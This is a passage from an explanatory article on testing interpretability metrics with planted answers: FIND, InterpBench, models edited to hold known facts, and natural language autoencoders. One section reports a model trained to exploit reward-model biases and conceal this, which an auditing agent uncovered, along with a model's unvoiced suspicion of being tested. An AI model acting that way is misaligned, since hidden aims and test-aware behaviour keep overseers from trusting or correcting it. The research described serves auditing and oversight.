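Most failures come from neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and an explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. Its precision is only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. But it correctly rejects 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs, so its balanced accuracy is

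½ × (10/10 + 9,980/9,990) ≈ 0.9995

A perfect explanation would score 1, and noise in any real experiment would hide a difference of 0.0005. Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell whether an explanation is too broad. A detection test with ten random inactive excerpts would include one of the ten exceptions only about 1% of the time.

Correlation has the same problem when half of the inputs are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with very high simulation scores. A random sample avoids this problem but has to be large to include enough inputs that activate the neuron. For human ratings of image models, *Beyond Top Activations* uses a model to select the most informative inputs, which cut the number needed for the same accuracy about 13-fold.

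These tests use correct labels, so they check the formula and the sample but not the language model that supplies the labels in practice. A score that uses F1 could still fail because the model misreads explanations. The damage is also random, whereas real mistakes usually follow a pattern. But replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories hardly changed the results.

They also compared the metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where training assigns each neuron a class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how well the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets close to 0. The averages cover several image and language models:

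| Metric | Quality of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs only | 0.88 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 here, although it failed the extra-labels test. Most wrong explanations in such a comparison are probably unrelated to the neuron, which makes them easy to reject. The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice between these two metrics. The same correlation formula scored 0.88 with one sample of inputs and 0.66 with another.

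### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown mechanisms by testing on computer functions they wrote themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 of them. Some do arithmetic or rearrange strings. Others imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to road transport or a component that returns the capital of any country outside South America. An explainer can run a function on inputs of its choice but has no access to the code.

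The benchmark was built to test explainers, but its results also show how much a description's score depends on the scoring method. For string functions, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each function both in code and in English. They ran the code on ten inputs and required exact matches. For the English, a second language model read the description and chose which of three input–output pairs fitted it. GPT-4 succeeded on 23% of the functions when the code was scored and 82% when the English was scored. Guessing would give 33% on the multiple-choice test, and a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated pairs.

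A language model can miss errors in a description even when it is given the correct one. Schwettmann and colleagues also tried having a language model grade how well each description matched the true one. They found this less sensitive than the multiple-choice test to small differences, such as that between "transportation" and "road transportation".

Some tests would still miss important omissions. For the function with an exception for South America, only two of the ten questions concern countries there, so a description that leaves out the exception can get the other eight right. The researchers could detect the omission more reliably by reporting results for the exception separately, as they suggest for users who care about particular kinds of error.

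The known answers are also slightly imperfect. Vicuna, a language model, simulates the imitation neurons by following written instructions. Its average response was 0.85 to words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 to unrelated words. An explanation that matches the instructions exactly may therefore fail on a few inputs where Vicuna did not follow them.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

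FIND shows only each function's inputs and outputs, so it cannot test claims about steps inside a model. To test such claims, researchers need a network whose internal workings they know. An earlier tool, Tracr, converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But most of those weights are zero, which makes the network very different from a trained one.

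In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to carry out known programs. They matched each step of the program to a part of the network and trained the network with interchange interventions, so that swapping a part's activation had the same effect as changing the matching step. Parts outside the intended circuit could still influence the answer, so the researchers also swapped the activations of those parts and penalised any change in the output.

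The collection has 86 small networks. In the 16 studied in detail, interchange interventions had large effects when made on parts inside the circuit and little effect when made on parts outside it. In the example shown, the distribution of weights was much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than to Tracr's.

They then compared five methods for finding circuits by how well each separated connections that belonged to the circuit from those that did not. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between these methods, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand,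 which are less certain. Testing on circuits that are known for certain can therefore settle such a comparison.

The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, which could put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The right answer also depended on the intervention. Replacing activations with averages confirmed the intended circuits, but setting them to zero made parts outside the circuits appear to matter. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that zeroing activations is widely considered unreliable.

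Researchers could use these networks to test a faithfulness score, as well as a method for finding circuits. They would score the true circuit, the same circuit with a part missing, and the same circuit with an unnecessary part added. The true circuit should score highest.

### Models edited to have a known reason

Explanations are hardest to tell apart when they support the same answer for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of such explanations by editing facts stored in a model. For example, they edited one version of the model so that Rihanna is a researcher and another so that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "because she is a researcher" is true only of the first.

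Both explanations are wrong about the world, so a judge who knows only the question and the answer has no good reason to prefer either. A faithfulness metric passes if it gives a higher score to the explanation that is true of the version being tested:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the true explanation scores higher / all pairs

For a metric that gives graded scores, guessing would be right about half the time. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks. These are the results for checking facts, the task on which the edits worked best:

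| Metric | What it measures | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Effect of replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Adding mistakes | Effect of inserting errors into the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | Stability when the reasoning is reworded | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning | Whether the same input words drive the answer and the reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 |
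| Simulatability | How much the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots looks like a good test on Qwen, but on Gemma it did worse than guessing, usually failing to give the true explanation the higher score. Validating the metric on Qwen alone would have missed this. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that shortened reasoning may be unlike the model's usual input, so the metric partly measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar text.

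They write that no metric exceeds 0.50 across all models and tasks, but in their results paraphrasing does so in all eight combinations of model and task. The margin is statistically significant in only five of them, and the highest score is 0.609. A metric that picks the true explanation six times in ten has some value but is a weak basis for judging a single explanation.

The figures near zero mean that the metric rarely separated the two explanations, not that it scored the false one higher. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result. For example, the graded version of the filler-token metric scored 0.824 on Qwen, while the yes-or-no version scored 0.008.

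For simulatability, ties follow from what it measures. Both explanations lead to the answer "No", so both should help a reader predict it.

### Checking that the planted reason is there

Testing a score against a known answer works only if the method used to plant that answer worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested their edits by checking whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly true explanation than to the false one. The models almost always did in the fact-checking task, but did less than half the time in an analogy task about capitals. On the analogy task, CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen. Neither figure is good evidence about the metric, because the researchers can't be confident which explanation was true.

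In the main experiment, the researchers edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt. They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. With MEMIT, the filler-token metric fell from 0.824 to 0.459 for fact-checking on Qwen, and early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484. The apparent success of both metrics therefore depended on how they planted the reason.

Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods across the metrics on this task. The correlation is this high because simulatability and counterfactual edits score close to zero with either method. Among the other six results, it is about −0.4. With only six points, this could easily be chance, but it does not support the claim that the choice of editing method makes little difference.

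The researchers tried four of the metrics on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The metrics did not consistently improve with model size, although the edits themselves seemed to work better in larger models.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Newer tools describe a model's internal state in ordinary sentences, so there is no fixed list of features to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed one such tool, the natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld criticise, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Training rewards a description when a second model can reconstruct the activation from it, so validation needs to test whether descriptions become more accurate as reconstruction improves.

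They tested this on five tasks where they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, it rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

They also found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. So a score based on reconstruction can rise without the descriptions becoming more accurate about the text.

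Reconstruction still gives some information about which claims are true. When the researchers deleted single claims from a description, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable, and claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

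These checks concern the model's input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what is happening inside the model are harder to check, so the researchers used a model that had been trained to have a particular aim. Its makers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. The makers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

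Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved strangely. By reading the descriptions and talking to the model, the agent could identify the hidden aim without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

This is a demanding test, because the agent had to recover a cause that the model was trained to conceal. But the result has limits:

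- The describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented study.
- The descriptions revealed the aim when they came from a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea.
- The researchers revised the grading rules after finding that an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that they had graded by hand.
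- The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of strange habits that the agent found.

An unaltered copy of Haiku would be a valuable control. If the tool also described hidden aims in that copy, its success on the altered model would be much less impressive.

When the true state is unknown, researchers can sometimes predict which way it should change. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. The rate tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's internal state towards or away from suspicion. But on a test involving blackmail, they found suspicion in the descriptions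 less often than the model openly expressed it. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question could change the results by about ten percentage points. The question can also suggest an answer. One oracle, when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

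Simpler tools that list concepts instead of writing sentences are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* that their J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the autoencoders' descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking them with other methods. This fits the evidence from tests with known answers, since a tool that makes many false claims can still point to what is worth investigating. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that monitoring models' internal activations has become more urgent because models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example,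 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### How much an easy case can show

Critics can object that planted mechanisms are simpler than natural ones. Each network in InterpBench does one small task, and a fact stated in a prompt is probably easier to trace than one spread across a model's weights. A score that works in these cases may fail on a large model. Gupta and colleagues accept this but argue that a method that can't recover a circuit in a tiny network will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model.

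A small calculation supports their reply. Suppose half of all proposed scores are valid, and that an easy test passes 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. A pass raises the probability that a score is valid from 50% to 61%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

A failure lowers it to 11%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

The percentages are invented, but whenever nearly all valid scores pass the test and many invalid ones do too, a failure is much more informative than a pass.

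This argument depends on the planted case being easy, and some planted cases are unusual rather than easy. A method that relies on gradients might fail on InterpBench because the gradients are abnormally small, yet work well on an ordinary model. A metric might fail on an edited model because the edit did not work. Before rejecting a score, researchers should therefore check that the planted mechanism is present and repeat the test with a different planting method.

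Researchers can also test a score on ordinary trained models, without planting a known answer. Oikarinen and colleagues used final-layer neurons, whose roles are known because training assigned them. This avoids the objection that the mechanism is artificial, though these neurons are probably among the easiest to explain.

Researchers can also make planted cases harder by planting two routes to the same answer in one network. Natural mechanisms often have several routes, like the two paths that Haiku uses for addition. A faithfulness score should be higher for an explanation that describes both planted routes than for one that describes either alone. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that each contain many circuits, which would be a step in this direction.
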